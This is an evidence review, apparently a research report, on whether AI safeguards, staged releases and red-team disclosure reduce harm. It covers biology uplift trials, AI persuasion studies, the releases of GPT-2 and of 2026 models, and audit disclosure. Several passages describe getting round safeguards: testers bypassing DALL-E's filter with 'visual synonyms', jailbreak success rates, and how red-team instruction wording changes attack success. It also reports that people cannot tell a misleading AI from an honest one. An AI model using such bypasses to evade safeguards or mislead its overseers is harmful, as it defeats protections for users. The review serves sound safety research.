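The trial that the Frontier Model Forum helped fund is probably the most careful hazard study with people so far. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether large language models (LLMs) help beginners learn laboratory skills that someone could also use to make a dangerous virus. They recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with little or no laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to a group that could use the leading models from Anthropic,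 Google DeepMind and OpenAI as well as the internet. The other 76 could use only the internet.

The participants worked in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They received safety training and a lesson in using LLMs, but no laboratory instructions, and had to choose their own materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The five tasks were using a pipette accurately, growing human cells, assembling DNA, producing a virus and measuring RNA, and participants could try each as often as they liked. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

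The main outcome was completing all three middle tasks, which form the core of building a virus from its genetic sequence. Four people in the LLM group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) did so. The ratio of the LLM group's success rate to the internet group's was 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62), so the result is compatible with LLM access either greatly reducing success or more than doubling it.

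The trial was inconclusive on this outcome because the tasks were harder than expected. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 40.4% with LLMs and 18.8% without. At the rates they observed, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

Other outcomes suggest that the LLMs helped somewhat. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the LLM group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The LLM group also succeeded about six days sooner. The researchers tracked 22 steps across four of the tasks, and for 21 of them, more of the LLM group reached the step.

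A later analysis combined all five tasks and estimated that LLMs made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95% credible interval was 0.74 to 2.62, meaning that the true value has a 95% probability of being in that range under the researchers' model. The researchers chose this analysis after seeing the low success rates, so it is weaker evidence than the planned comparison. The result makes a very large benefit from mid-2025 models unlikely, but doesn't rule out one large enough to be worrying, and the benefit could be larger with newer models or more skilled users.

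### The persuasion experiments

Experiments on persuasion have been much larger. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four randomised experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In three of them, people rated a UK policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with an AI system or a human persuader, and rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

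| Human persuaders | Shift they caused, compared with control | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly recruited people | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |

In the fourth experiment, participants could donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers raised donations by 6.6 pence per person compared with the control group, and the AI raised them by 21.3 pence.

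When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinion among those who replied had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. A single conversation therefore seems to have a small lasting effect, though people may talk to AI systems many times.

One part of the research tested something like a safeguard by restricting the AI to the debaters' pace, about 51 words and 92 seconds per message. The unrestricted AI averaged 294 words in under a second. The restricted AI was 4.2 points less persuasive, a loss of about 30% of its effect, and did no better than debaters who had practised against the AI. Hackenburg and colleagues added this group to learn why AI is so persuasive, not to propose a speed limit. It would be a crude safeguard, because the number of checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation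 to 12, and a limit on length can't remove only the false ones.

People were also poor judges of those claims. The share of false claims had almost no correlation (0.05) with whether people felt that their partner had lied or made things up. Relying on human overseers is therefore risky, because an overseer could find a misleading AI as convincing and informative as an honest one.

Participants did not know whether they were talking to a person or an AI. An extra group that knew it was talking to an AI would have tested disclosure in a long conversation. Gallegos and colleagues tested disclosure only on a single message.

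### The missing safeguard arm

In the biology trial, the LLM group used models without safety classifiers. A further group, or arm, could have used the same models with the classifiers on. Like the third group in the hypothetical email experiment, it would have shown how much of the hazard the safeguard removes. Unlike tests on copies of a model, it could also have shown what people do after a refusal, such as rephrase the request, search the web or give up.

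Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, ran a study with the opposite gap. They gave 57 novices biology problems to solve on a computer, with or without LLMs. Ten participants alternated between the two conditions in a fixed order, and the other 47 worked in only one. Access to LLMs raised accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. The models had their usual safeguards, and 89.6% of participants who used the models gave no sign of difficulty getting past the safeguards.

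Zhang and colleagues' conclusion that current safeguards "hardly even mitigate" dangerous use goes further than their evidence. Participants may have mentioned no difficulty because the safeguards were weak, or because the questions were too mild to trigger them. The study had no group that used unguarded models, so it can't show how much the safeguards reduced accuracy, if at all. Comparing its results with the biology trial's can't fill this gap, because one took place on computers and the other in a laboratory.

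| Study | Group without AI | AI without the safeguard | AI with the safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No |
| Zhang and colleagues | Yes | No | Yes |
| Costello and colleagues | No | Yes | Yes, but in separate experiments |
| *Designing Against Deskilling* | Yes | Yes | Yes |

An arXiv search in October 2026 found no 2026 uplift study that compared models with and without safeguards in a single trial. This is weak evidence that none exists, since developers also describe uplift studies in system cards, which the search did not cover. Guidance for such studies doesn't necessarily call for this comparison either. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) recommends at least three conditions (people alone, AI alone, and people with AI), but comparing these does not isolate the effect of a safeguard.

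The closest trials are Costello and colleagues' experiments on conspiracy theories. The first used a version of GPT-4o without safeguards, and the second used the standard version, which has OpenAI's safeguards. When the standard model argued for a theory, belief rose by 11.9 points, compared with 13.6 for the version without safeguards. The difference was not statistically significant, and both versions tried to persuade people in 97% of those conversations. In a third experiment, the researchers instructed the standard model to use only accurate arguments. It then raised belief by 4.6 points, but was still about as good at talking people out of a theory. Unlike a limit on length, this safeguard mostly weakened the misleading arguments.

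The three experiments recruited their participants separately, so people were not randomly assigned between safeguards. The drop from 11.9 to 4.6 points is probably too large to be explained by differences between the samples, but such differences could easily hide or create a gap of 1.7 points. The instruction protects people only if whoever sets up the chatbot includes it, and a propagandist would leave it out. Refusal by the model would be harder to avoid, and GPT-5.2, a newer model, almost always refused to promote the theories.

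Adding a safeguard arm to a laboratory trial sounds simple. One of the biology trial's researchers, writing for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, describes adding another AI model as "straightforward" once a trial has its participants. But a safeguard's effect can be smaller than the hazard it reduces, and smaller effects need more people. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference between success rates $p_1$ and $p_2$ at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

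$$n\approx 7.85\times\frac{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

If LLMs really raise success at growing cells from 55.3% to 68.8%, a trial would need about 200 people per group to detect a safeguard that removed this whole benefit, and about 780 per group to detect one that removed half of it. The biology trial had 76 or 77 per group. Researchers could use fewer people if they measured progress through the steps of each task instead of final success, because many more participants make some progress than finish.

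Trials that use harmless practice tasks can also make an effective classifier look useless. A classifier built to stop weapons research may allow questions about growing ordinary cells. The group with the classifier would then get the same help as the group without it, even if the classifier would block every dangerous request. Researchers could avoid this by training a version of the classifier to block the practice task, but they would also need evidence that this version blocks that task about as reliably as the original blocks weapons research.

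## What is known about the effect of staged release?

Staged release means giving people access to a model in steps instead of all at once. Developers have done this since at least 2019, including with several of the most capable models of 2026. But nobody appears to have published a study that compares a staged release with an unstaged one. The evidence consists of one well-documented case without a control, some counts of software flaws, and arguments about how staged release should work.

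### What developers hold back, and why

| What differs between stages | Example | Main benefit claimed |
|---|---|---|
| Model size | OpenAI released GPT-2 in four sizes, smallest first | Experience with a small model informs the decision about a larger one |
| Users | Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to about 50 organisations | Defenders can repair their software before attackers have the same tool |
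| Capabilities | OpenAI reserved GPT-6 Astra's advanced hacking skills for selected testers | The riskiest functions wait while the rest of the model goes on sale |
| Strength of safeguards | Anthropic offers one model as Claude Fable 5.1 and, with fewer restrictions, as Claude Mythos 5.1 | Approved users can do sensitive work that the developer blocks for everyone else |

The last two rows overlap, because a developer usually withholds a capability by making the model refuse to use it.

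All four variants are supposed to give the developer time to find faults. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) recommends starting with a few selected customers, so that a fault does less harm before the developer notices it. Suppose a model makes a dangerous error once in 100,000 conversations. If 1,000 early users have 100 conversations each, the error has a 63% chance of occurring at least once. If a million users have 100 conversations each, the error occurs about 1,000 times.

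Staged release works for accidents, but less well for misuse if the early users are vetted, because vetted users are the least likely to attempt it. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025), which covers sexual videos made without the subject's consent, therefore stresses watching how real users behave before a developer releases a model's weights. It also found that developers of popular open-weight video generators rarely reported measures against this abuse.

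Staging is also meant to give security teams and lawmakers time to prepare, and readers time to become more sceptical. It also preserves the option to stop, because a developer can change or switch off a model that runs on its own servers but loses that option once the weights are public. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) describes how Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service, intending to release the weights later, but somebody leaked them after 12 days.

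### GPT-2 in 2019

GPT-2 was a language model that could write coherent paragraphs, which was unusual at the time. OpenAI worried that people would use it to produce fake news, impersonate others in emails and automate abusive posts. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) is OpenAI's own account of what it did instead of releasing the whole model in February 2019.

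| Month in 2019 | Model released | Released with it |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million parameters | A paper and a blog post |
| May | 355 million | Sample texts from all four sizes, to help others build detectors |
| August | 774 million | The first version of the report |
| November | 1.5 billion | A detector and the updated report |

Between stages, OpenAI monitored websites and anonymous forums with a history of spreading disinformation and organising hate campaigns. It found discussions of misuse and a few explicit plans, but no direct misuse of GPT-2. The people involved seemed to know little about machine learning, and the discussions had declined by mid-May. Solaiman and colleagues think media attention after the first release had prompted the discussions.

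Four outside institutions studied the larger models before their public release. Researchers at Cornell University showed people the most readable fake news stories that GPT-2 had written. People found the stories from the 355-million-parameter model credible about 66% of the time, compared with around 75% for the two larger models, which was similar to real *New York Times* articles. A follow-up that used stories that were not hand-picked found a smaller gap between the two largest models than between the 355- and 774-million-parameter ones. Staging releases by size is meant to produce findings like this one, which suggested that the final stage would add less risk than the one before.

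OpenAI also worked on detecting generated text. A simple detector identified text from the smallest model with 88% accuracy and text from the largest with only 74%, where guessing would score 50%. The detector that OpenAI released in November reached about 95% on the largest model. The delay also gave other researchers time to work on detectors, using the sample texts available since May.

Solaiman and colleagues reported "minimal evidence of misuse" and concluded that this, along with the benefits they had seen, justified releasing the full model. They expected staging to affect mainly attackers with low or moderate skills. They could not observe what states and other well-resourced groups were doing, although they knew that several governments had experimented with language models.

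None of this shows what staging achieved, because there is no comparison case in which OpenAI released GPT-2 all at once. The delay may have prevented misuse, or GPT-2 may have been a poor tool for misuse because a person still had to check its output to get convincing messages reliably. Misuse may also have happened where OpenAI wasn't looking. The report came out with the largest model, so its monitoring covers only the months before the public had that model. A report published a year later could at least have made an uncontrolled comparison of the periods before and after the November release.

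The delay was also shorter than it looks, because students elsewhere replicated GPT-2 independently. One at the Technical University of Munich decided not to publish, but a group at Brown University published a similar model in August, partly to show that it could be done.

Releasing a model to some groups before others can also limit what outsiders report. OpenAI required its partners to submit their papers 30 days before publication and get its written approval, which it could refuse only on safety grounds. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) later proposed that a neutral board choose who gets early access, so that auditors wouldn't have to fear losing access if they published something unflattering.

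### The releases of 2026

The reasons for staging in 2026 were more serious than fake news. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published two days before GPT-6 Astra launched, reports that the model can find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI delayed parts of the model's development and release while it strengthened protections. It then gave the full hacking capabilities to what Fortune (2026) called a small group of "alpha testers" responsible for protecting critical infrastructure. A limited set of organisations got the model on 3 September. The version that OpenAI promised to paying users "in the coming days" refuses advanced cybersecurity tasks.

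OpenAI published many test results. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a test of attempts to get round its cyber safeguards, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on launch day, reported that Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 programming tasks. These figures compare two models rather than two release methods, and they predate the rollout, so they don't cover misuse, faults or patches during it. OpenAI (2026) has since updated Astra's system card, but the changes it lists for 22 and 29 September are corrected scores, notes on evaluations and descriptions of newer products.

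Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes them as two configurations of the same model. Anyone can use Fable, which has extra safeguards against dangerous work in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos has looser safeguards, and eWeek's *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (2026) reports that Anthropic offers it only to approved organisations in the United States. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that the safeguards on the earlier Fable 5 passed risky requests to a weaker model that could not complete them.

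Fable and Mythos are the same model with different safeguards, but Anthropic chooses who gets Mythos, so comparing their users isn't a controlled experiment. If Mythos users cause fewer incidents than Fable users, the reason may only be that Anthropic approved careful organisations. A system card dated the day of release can't cover what either group did afterwards.

In April, Anthropic gave an earlier restricted model, Claude Mythos Preview, to about 50 organisations in a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could find and fix flaws in important software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported in May that the company and its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical, according to Techzine. Anthropic also claimed that its partners were finding bugs much faster than before, according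 to Engadget's *Anthropic says Mythos has already found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities*.

These numbers are evidence that the model is useful, but not that restricting it was. The partners would presumably have found many of the same flaws if Anthropic had sold the model to everyone. The benefit of the restriction is in the flaws that attackers would otherwise have exploited first, which a count of discoveries doesn't include. Flaws also remain dangerous until someone patches them. In June, Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026) complained that almost none of the flaws had been patched and that Anthropic would not release details. Anthropic acknowledged that verifying, disclosing and patching flaws had become the bottleneck, and later planned to shift its support towards that work.

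On 30 September, Google first gave Gemini 4 Argon to trusted cyber defenders, in a version without cyber guardrails. Google said it was still adjusting the guardrails with feedback from early testers, according to Help Net Security's *Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws* (2026). CNA's *Google launches flagship AI model Gemini 4 Argon for developers, businesses* reported that Google released the model to developers and businesses worldwide thirteen days later. It also reported Google's announcement that it would open its Fairwind Program, which gives vetted defenders the version without guardrails, to hundreds more partners.

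| Release | Who got the less restricted version | Outcome data found |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Selected testers, then more approved defenders | None from the rollout |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | Approved US organisations | None for this model; counts of flaws for Mythos Preview |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google's own teams and trusted defenders | One critical flaw in hospital software |

Google did not say whether anyone had patched the hospital flaw. The usage figures it published at the wide release are about programming. For example, code that its teams submitted with AI agents rose by more than 35%.

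### Looking for a controlled estimate

A search on 4 December 2026 found no study with a control group, randomised or not, that estimated how staged release affects misuse, the faults people find or the patches they make. This finding is based on excerpts from the results of one arXiv query, "staged release of AI models effect on misuse", which returned six results, and one news query, which returned ten.

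Two queries fall far short of a systematic search and could easily have missed a study in an economics or security journal, or one that used terms such as "early access" or "gated deployment" instead of "staged release". The cell for staged release in an evidence map should therefore stay blank for now rather than be marked as empty. The result is also not evidence against staged release.

### Why a comparison is hard

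A developer releases each model only once, so it can't compare a staged release with an immediate full release of the same model. Comparing different models can mislead because developers stage the ones that worry them most. Suppose staging halves misuse. A dangerous model that would have led to 100 incidents leads to 50 when staged, while a fairly harmless one released to everyone at once leads to 20. The comparison would make staging look harmful even though it prevented 50 incidents. Medical researchers have the same problem when doctors give a drug mainly to their sickest patients.

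People who can't get one model may use another. If a staged release keeps 100 fraudsters away from a new model and 80 of them turn to a rival, the developer's records will show 100 fewer fraudsters, but the total number using AI models will have fallen by 20 at most. Researchers would need data from several companies to see this, and open-weight models that people run on their own computers leave no central record.

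The benefits also spread beyond the group with early access. A defender who repairs a widely used program makes it safer for everybody, including the organisations a researcher might use as controls. Comparing those organisations with the early users would understate the benefit. Monitoring can distort the result in the other direction, because a developer that watches 50 partners closely will probably notice more faults per user than one that watches millions.

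### How long a head start lasts

Even a perfectly enforced delay helps only until attackers can get an equivalent model elsewhere. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimated in May 2026 that open-weight models were about four months behind the leading models. The lag for a particular skill, such as hacking, could be longer or shorter.

Let $D$ be the number of days before a developer releases a capability to everyone and $L$ the number of days before an equivalent open-weight model appears. Suppose defenders repair half of the remaining flaws every $h$ days. The share they repair before attackers catch up is then

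$$1-2^{-\min(D,L)/h}$$

If $h$ is 60 days, a 13-day head start is enough to repair 14% of the flaws, and a 120-day head start 75%. If $h$ is 180 days, the shares are only 5% and 37%. Repairs this slow are realistic, as Infosecurity Magazine's *What Fronter AI Models Like Mythos and GPT-Cyber Mean for Modern Cybersecurity* notes that organisations can take months to apply even critical patches. A nine-month delay, like GPT-2's, would give a head start of at most 120 days if an equivalent open-weight model appeared after 120 days.

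Google's head start is probably longer than the 13 days between Argon's two releases, because the public version has guardrails. An attacker would have to get around them or wait for another model.

The formula may still be too optimistic, since attackers don't need an equivalent model to exploit what defenders find. Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, reports that GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, located flaws in the Firefox browser from security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users. It then built working attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. Even a rumour of a flaw may be enough. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, quotes a developer whose AI agents found a flaw when he knew only roughly what it was about.

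Defenders may not be the only ones who know about a flaw, even from the start. The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* describes a researcher who reported a flaw in an online shop and learned that he was the eleventh person to do so in six weeks. In another case, Linux distributors had agreed on five days of secrecy to prepare patches, but others who had independently found the same kind of flaw published it within hours.

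A head start helps defenders most when they can repair software quickly and send the repairs to users immediately. Programmes that count only the flaws their partners find don't measure how quickly those flaws are repaired or how quickly users get the repairs, which are harder to achieve than finding the flaws.

### Staging without trials

The best argument for staging releases without evidence from a trial is that a developer can end an unnecessary delay at any time but can't take back dangerous weights once it has published them. If a two-week delay costs $10 million and a serious fault would cost $1 billion, the delay is worthwhile when it has more than a 1% chance of preventing that fault. Nobody knows the true chance, but 1% seems plausible for a model that can attack well-protected systems.

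The argument is weaker for long delays and for models with close substitutes. Delays also have downsides for people other than the developers. *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)* (2020) summarises the objection that staging holds back benefits as well as harms and makes it harder for independent researchers to evaluate a model. Cyber defenders can lose out too. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many had found that leading models refused their requests, which is partly why OpenAI offered vetted defenders a more permissive model.

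Sceptics think staging mainly serves the companies. Schneier on Security called Glasswing "a fantastic PR move" and disputed that Mythos finds flaws better than other models do. An OpenAI spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that Astra's limited launch would also give the company time to add computing capacity for a very large model. Restricted access is also partly a product, since OpenAI regards sales of defensive cybersecurity as a critical source of revenue.

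O'Shei (2026), in *Gating GPT-6 Cyber buys time but shifts the risk*, raises a related concern about a later model that OpenAI restricted to vetted defenders. He accepts that restriction gains time, but argues that it favours companies that can afford expensive contracts over the volunteers who maintain the open-source software those companies rely on. This criticism applies less well to Glasswing, in which the Linux Foundation took part. The foundation's head said in KIOS's *How AI is getting better at finding security holes* (2026) that some Linux kernel maintainers had begun experimenting with Mythos Preview.

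Staged release can protect people even when a company profits from it, but the commercial motive makes the company's own account of the benefits less reliable. A release that changed because of what the company learned in the first stage would be better evidence. Google's adjustments to Argon's guardrails may be an example, though Google has not published what they were. OpenAI's pauses before Astra's launch were costly, which suggests they were more than publicity, but they followed internal tests and an earlier security incident, not experience with early users. OpenAI's plan to widen access within days also left little time to learn from those users. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* estimates that substantial research on a model's social effects takes weeks or months, and sometimes years.

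## Does disclosing red-team and audit findings make systems safer?

Early testers make a model safer only if somebody acts on what they find. A developer who is told about a fault can fix it. Public disclosure can also put pressure on the developer and warn users, but it can teach attackers a new technique. The closest controlled comparisons cover face analysis software, freely available models and ordinary computer programs. They suggest that companies respond when outsiders report faults, but none cleanly separates the effect of publicity from that of a private report.

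### Finding, reporting and publishing a fault

Discussions of red-teaming often combine three acts, and each needs its own control group.

| Act | How it could reduce harm | Fair comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Looking for faults | Somebody learns of a fault before attackers do | A similar model that nobody red-teamed |
| Telling the developer | The developer can repair the fault or delay the release | Similar faults that the finders keep to themselves |
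| Telling the public | The developer comes under pressure, and users, regulators and rival developers can take precautions | Similar faults that only the developer hears about |

When a developer's own staff find a fault, the developer already knows about it. Outsiders have to report a fault as a separate step, but a study in which they withheld dangerous faults would be hard to justify.

*OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes how outside testers of the image generator DALL-E privately reported a way past its defences against sexual images. They used "visual synonyms", descriptions of harmless things that look like the forbidden ones. OpenAI strengthened the defences before release. The report very probably caused the repair, but OpenAI's own staff might have found the trick later, and nobody knows how much misuse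 the repair prevented.

Publishing an attack could help criminals copy it. Lee (2024), in *No Safety Without Standards*, warns that published findings could give adversaries "a blueprint for exploitation". Disclosure could also lead developers to stop looking for faults. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, cite legal scholars who warned that a written record of a model's risks could later help someone sue the developer for negligence. A rule that forces developers to publish could therefore reduce the number of faults found, and a study that counted only repairs would miss this effect.

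### What companies have published

Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, examined six red-teaming exercises on models such as GPT-4, Bing Chat and Claude 2, and found no standard for reporting the results. The organisers published specific examples of harmful behaviour in only three of the six cases, releasing all 38,961 attacks in one and a selection in the other two. Anthropic withheld its national security findings as too sensitive and was piloting a way to share them with selected parties.

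Withholding the most dangerous findings is sensible, but it makes published and withheld findings difficult to compare. If companies publish mild faults and withhold severe ones, the published faults may be easier to repair. A researcher who compared the two groups could then conclude that publication sped up repairs that would have been quick anyway.

The exercises also differed in what the testers had time to look for. Feffer and colleagues report that crowd workers with little time tended to focus on risks where attacks were easy to find, so harder ones may have gone untested. A short list of published faults can therefore mean either that a model is fairly safe or that the testing was limited.

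### How instructions change the findings

The instructions that testers receive also affect what they find. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 228 works, 38 on red-teaming by people and 190 on automated methods. The instructions varied in 13 ways, including length, the risks they named, and whether they gave examples or defined harm. Some testers received little more than a request to make the AI behave badly, while others got several hundred words of rules and strategies.

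The researchers then ran controlled simulations in which an AI model played the red team. They took instructions from five real exercises, run by Anthropic, Meta, the security company Gray Swan, the Korean university KAIST and the UK AI Security Institute, and rewrote each set for three kinds of harm (physical, psychological and loss of autonomy) at three levels of detail. For physical harm, the levels were physical harm in general, loss of life, and loss of life with an emphasis on instructions for making the poison ricin.

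This produced 45 sets of instructions. The same attacking model wrote 100 attacks from each set, and the researchers tried each attack on five open-weight models, for a total of 22,500 attempts. Another AI model judged whether each attempt succeeded, and 20,812 results were usable.

| Feature of the instructions | Share of attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Harm named broadly, in some detail, or precisely | 18.3%, 16.1%, 17.3% |
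| Short, medium or long | 18.0%, 14.9%, 19.2% |
| With or without examples | 21.7%, 14.4% |
| With or without a definition of harm | 15.1%, 18.7% |

The evidence is strongest for the level of detail, because the researchers varied it deliberately. The level of detail had a small effect overall, but its effect on a particular model could be large. Against GLM-5.2, one of the larger models, broad instructions about physical harm succeeded 13.9% of the time, while more specific ones succeeded only about 5% of the time, probably because they triggered refusals. A red team told to test only for the worst harms might therefore miss a weakness that a vaguer request would reveal.

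The findings on length, examples and definitions are weaker. These features depended largely on which of the five original sets the instructions came from, so another difference between the sets could explain the results. The researchers found the same pattern with a more advanced model as the attacker, but this doesn't rule out that explanation if the instructions had the same origins. Human testers might also react differently from models.

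Even so, the results suggest that a change in red-team instructions could be mistaken for an effect of disclosure. Suppose a red team uses instructions with examples, publishes its findings, and returns a year later with instructions that have no examples. At the rates in the table, its success rate would fall by a third, from 21.7% to 14.4%, and the model would look safer even if the developer had changed nothing.

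Feffer and colleagues want red teams to publish their instructions, or at least describe them when the full text would help attackers. They call a success rate without its instructions "uninterpretable". That is a fair description of a low rate, but a single successful attack shows that a weakness exists, whatever the tester was told to do.

### Companies named in a public audit

The best-known comparison between companies with and without publicly disclosed faults comes from face analysis. In May 2017, the Gender Shades audit tested commercial software that guesses a person's gender from a photograph. Products from Microsoft, IBM and Megvii (maker of Face++) made far more errors on women with darker skin than on men with lighter skin. The auditors published the results in February 2018 and named the companies.

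*Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the test in August 2018 and added two companies that the first audit had not named, Amazon and Kairos. The gap in the table is the highest group error rate minus the lowest, in percentage points.

| Company | Named in 2018 | Overall error, 2017 | Overall error, 2018 | Gap, 2017 | Gap, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 6.2% | 0.5% | 20.8 | 1.5 |
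| Face++ | Yes | 9.9% | 1.6% | 33.7 | 3.6 |
| IBM | Yes | 12.1% | 4.4% | 34.4 | 16.7 |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 6.6% | Not tested | 22.5 |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 8.7% | Not tested | 31.4 |

All three companies named in the audit released new versions within seven months. Their error rates for women with darker skin fell by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points, while their error rates for men with lighter skin, which were already low, hardly changed. This is good evidence that the audit mattered, because general progress would probably not have been so concentrated in the group for which the audit had criticized the systems. IBM and Microsoft also mentioned Gender Shades when they announced their updates.

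The comparison with Amazon and Kairos is weaker evidence than it seems, because nobody had tested their products in 2017 and a difference-in-differences calculation is therefore impossible. If Amazon's overall error had been 16% that year, it would have fallen by about as much as the errors of the named companies. The researchers also chose Amazon because police were using its software, and Kairos because it had responded publicly to the audit. The audit may therefore have led Kairos to start improving its product, which would make the effect of disclosure look smaller than it was.

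The study also can't separate the effect of publicity from the effect of private notice. The auditors sent their results to the three companies on 19 December 2017, about seven weeks before the first press report. IBM released its new version 66 days after receiving the results, only two weeks after the press report, so it had probably begun work before the publicity. But IBM may have hurried because it expected the audit to become public. Separating the two effects would require another group of companies that received a private report and knew that nobody would publish it.

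The follow-up shows why outsiders should repeat the test themselves. On its own version of the audit, IBM reported an error rate of 3.46% for women with darker skin, but it counted only answers in which the software was at least 99% confident. The outside test found an error rate of 16.97%. The improvement was also narrow. Companies can improve performance on the task that an audit measures, in this case guessing gender, while neglecting related tasks such as matching faces. A later US government study of 189 face recognition algorithms found that false matches were 10 to 100 times more common for Asian and African American faces than for white faces, depending on the algorithm.

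The pressure to look no worse than competitors probably affects AI developers today too. The lesson applies best to audits of faults such as bias or unsafe medical advice, where a published error rate gives attackers little help. It applies less well to jailbreaks because attackers will look for a way around any repair, which isn't a problem when a developer retrains face-analysis software on more varied photographs.

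### Adding documentation to public models

Disclosure can also work through users, who may choose or use models differently once they know more. *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) analysed 32,111 model cards on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models. Model cards are short documents that describe how a model works and what it is for. Developers described training in 74.3% of the cards, but limitations in only 17.4% and evaluation in 15.4%.

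Liang and colleagues also ran an experiment in which a Hugging Face employee wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation, with 92 similar models as controls. They used difference-in-differences to compare weekly downloads in the three weeks before and after.

The employee added the cards in two batches. In the batch of 16 models, downloads rose by 29.0% (95% confidence interval 10.6% to 47.5%), while downloads of the controls did not change significantly. In the batch of 26, downloads rose by 2.2%, about the same as the 2.4% rise among the controls. Liang and colleagues suggest that the Thanksgiving holiday may have hidden an effect in the larger batch, but this is unconvincing because the holiday fell within three weeks of both uploads and affected the controls too. A few unusual models in the smaller batch could explain the difference just as well.

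Downloads also don't measure safety, since a fall might be the better result if a card revealed a serious fault. But the design would suit open-weight models, which are numerous enough to form a control group. Researchers could add audit findings to the pages of randomly chosen models and check whether people switch to safer ones or add a filter. There are too few leading commercial models for this, and many people use whichever one their employer has bought.

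### What happened when people published software flaws

Security researchers have argued for decades about whether to publish a software flaw before the vendor has a patch ready. Advocates of immediate publication think it makes vendors work faster, while opponents think it leaves users defenceless.

Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2010) examined how disclosure affects vendors in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*. In 2005, the same four researchers had concluded that early disclosure led vendors to release patches earlier. Vendors also released patches faster when CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates responses to software flaws, published the flaw. A 2016 post on the blog Shape of Code plotted the researchers' data from 2001 to 2003 and presented the graph as a challenge to the popular belief that publicity speeds up patches.

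Simply comparing patch times for published and unpublished flaws can mislead, because people don't choose at random which flaws to publish. A researcher whom a vendor has ignored is more likely to go public, so the published flaws may include many that the vendor would have been slow to patch anyway. Publicity could then speed up every patch and still appear to have no effect.

The effect on attackers is a separate question. Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006), in *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?*, start with a model of when an attack is worthwhile. In slightly simplified form, the number of attacks is

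$$A=N\,m\,k\,F\big(k\,[\,b\,v(1-\theta)-c\,]\big)$$

Here $N$ is the number of potential attackers, $m$ is the share who know about the flaw, and $k$ is the number of attacks each attacker can launch. A share $v$ of systems has the flaw, and a share $\theta$ of users has installed the patch, so an attack succeeds with probability $v(1-\theta)$. Success is worth $b$ to the attacker, and each attempt costs $c$. $F(x)$ is the share of attackers who can get a working attack tool for less than $x$.

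Publication increases $m$ and makes tools cheaper, both of which lead to more attacks. But it also leads users to protect themselves, which makes attacks less profitable. The model alone doesn't determine which effect is larger.

Arora and colleagues measured how disclosure and patching affected attacks, using data from 14 honeypots, decoy computers with no legitimate users, during nine periods of five to seven days in 2002 and 2003. They matched the attacks to 328 randomly selected flaws. Attacks on secret flaws rose slowly until publication and then fell quickly. Patching a flaw that was already public reduced attacks, although they gradually increased again. Patching a secret flaw caused a spike in attacks followed by a slow decline, probably because attackers could locate the flaw from the patch. Honeypots can't detect attacks aimed at a particular organisation, so the results apply mainly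 to indiscriminate attacks.

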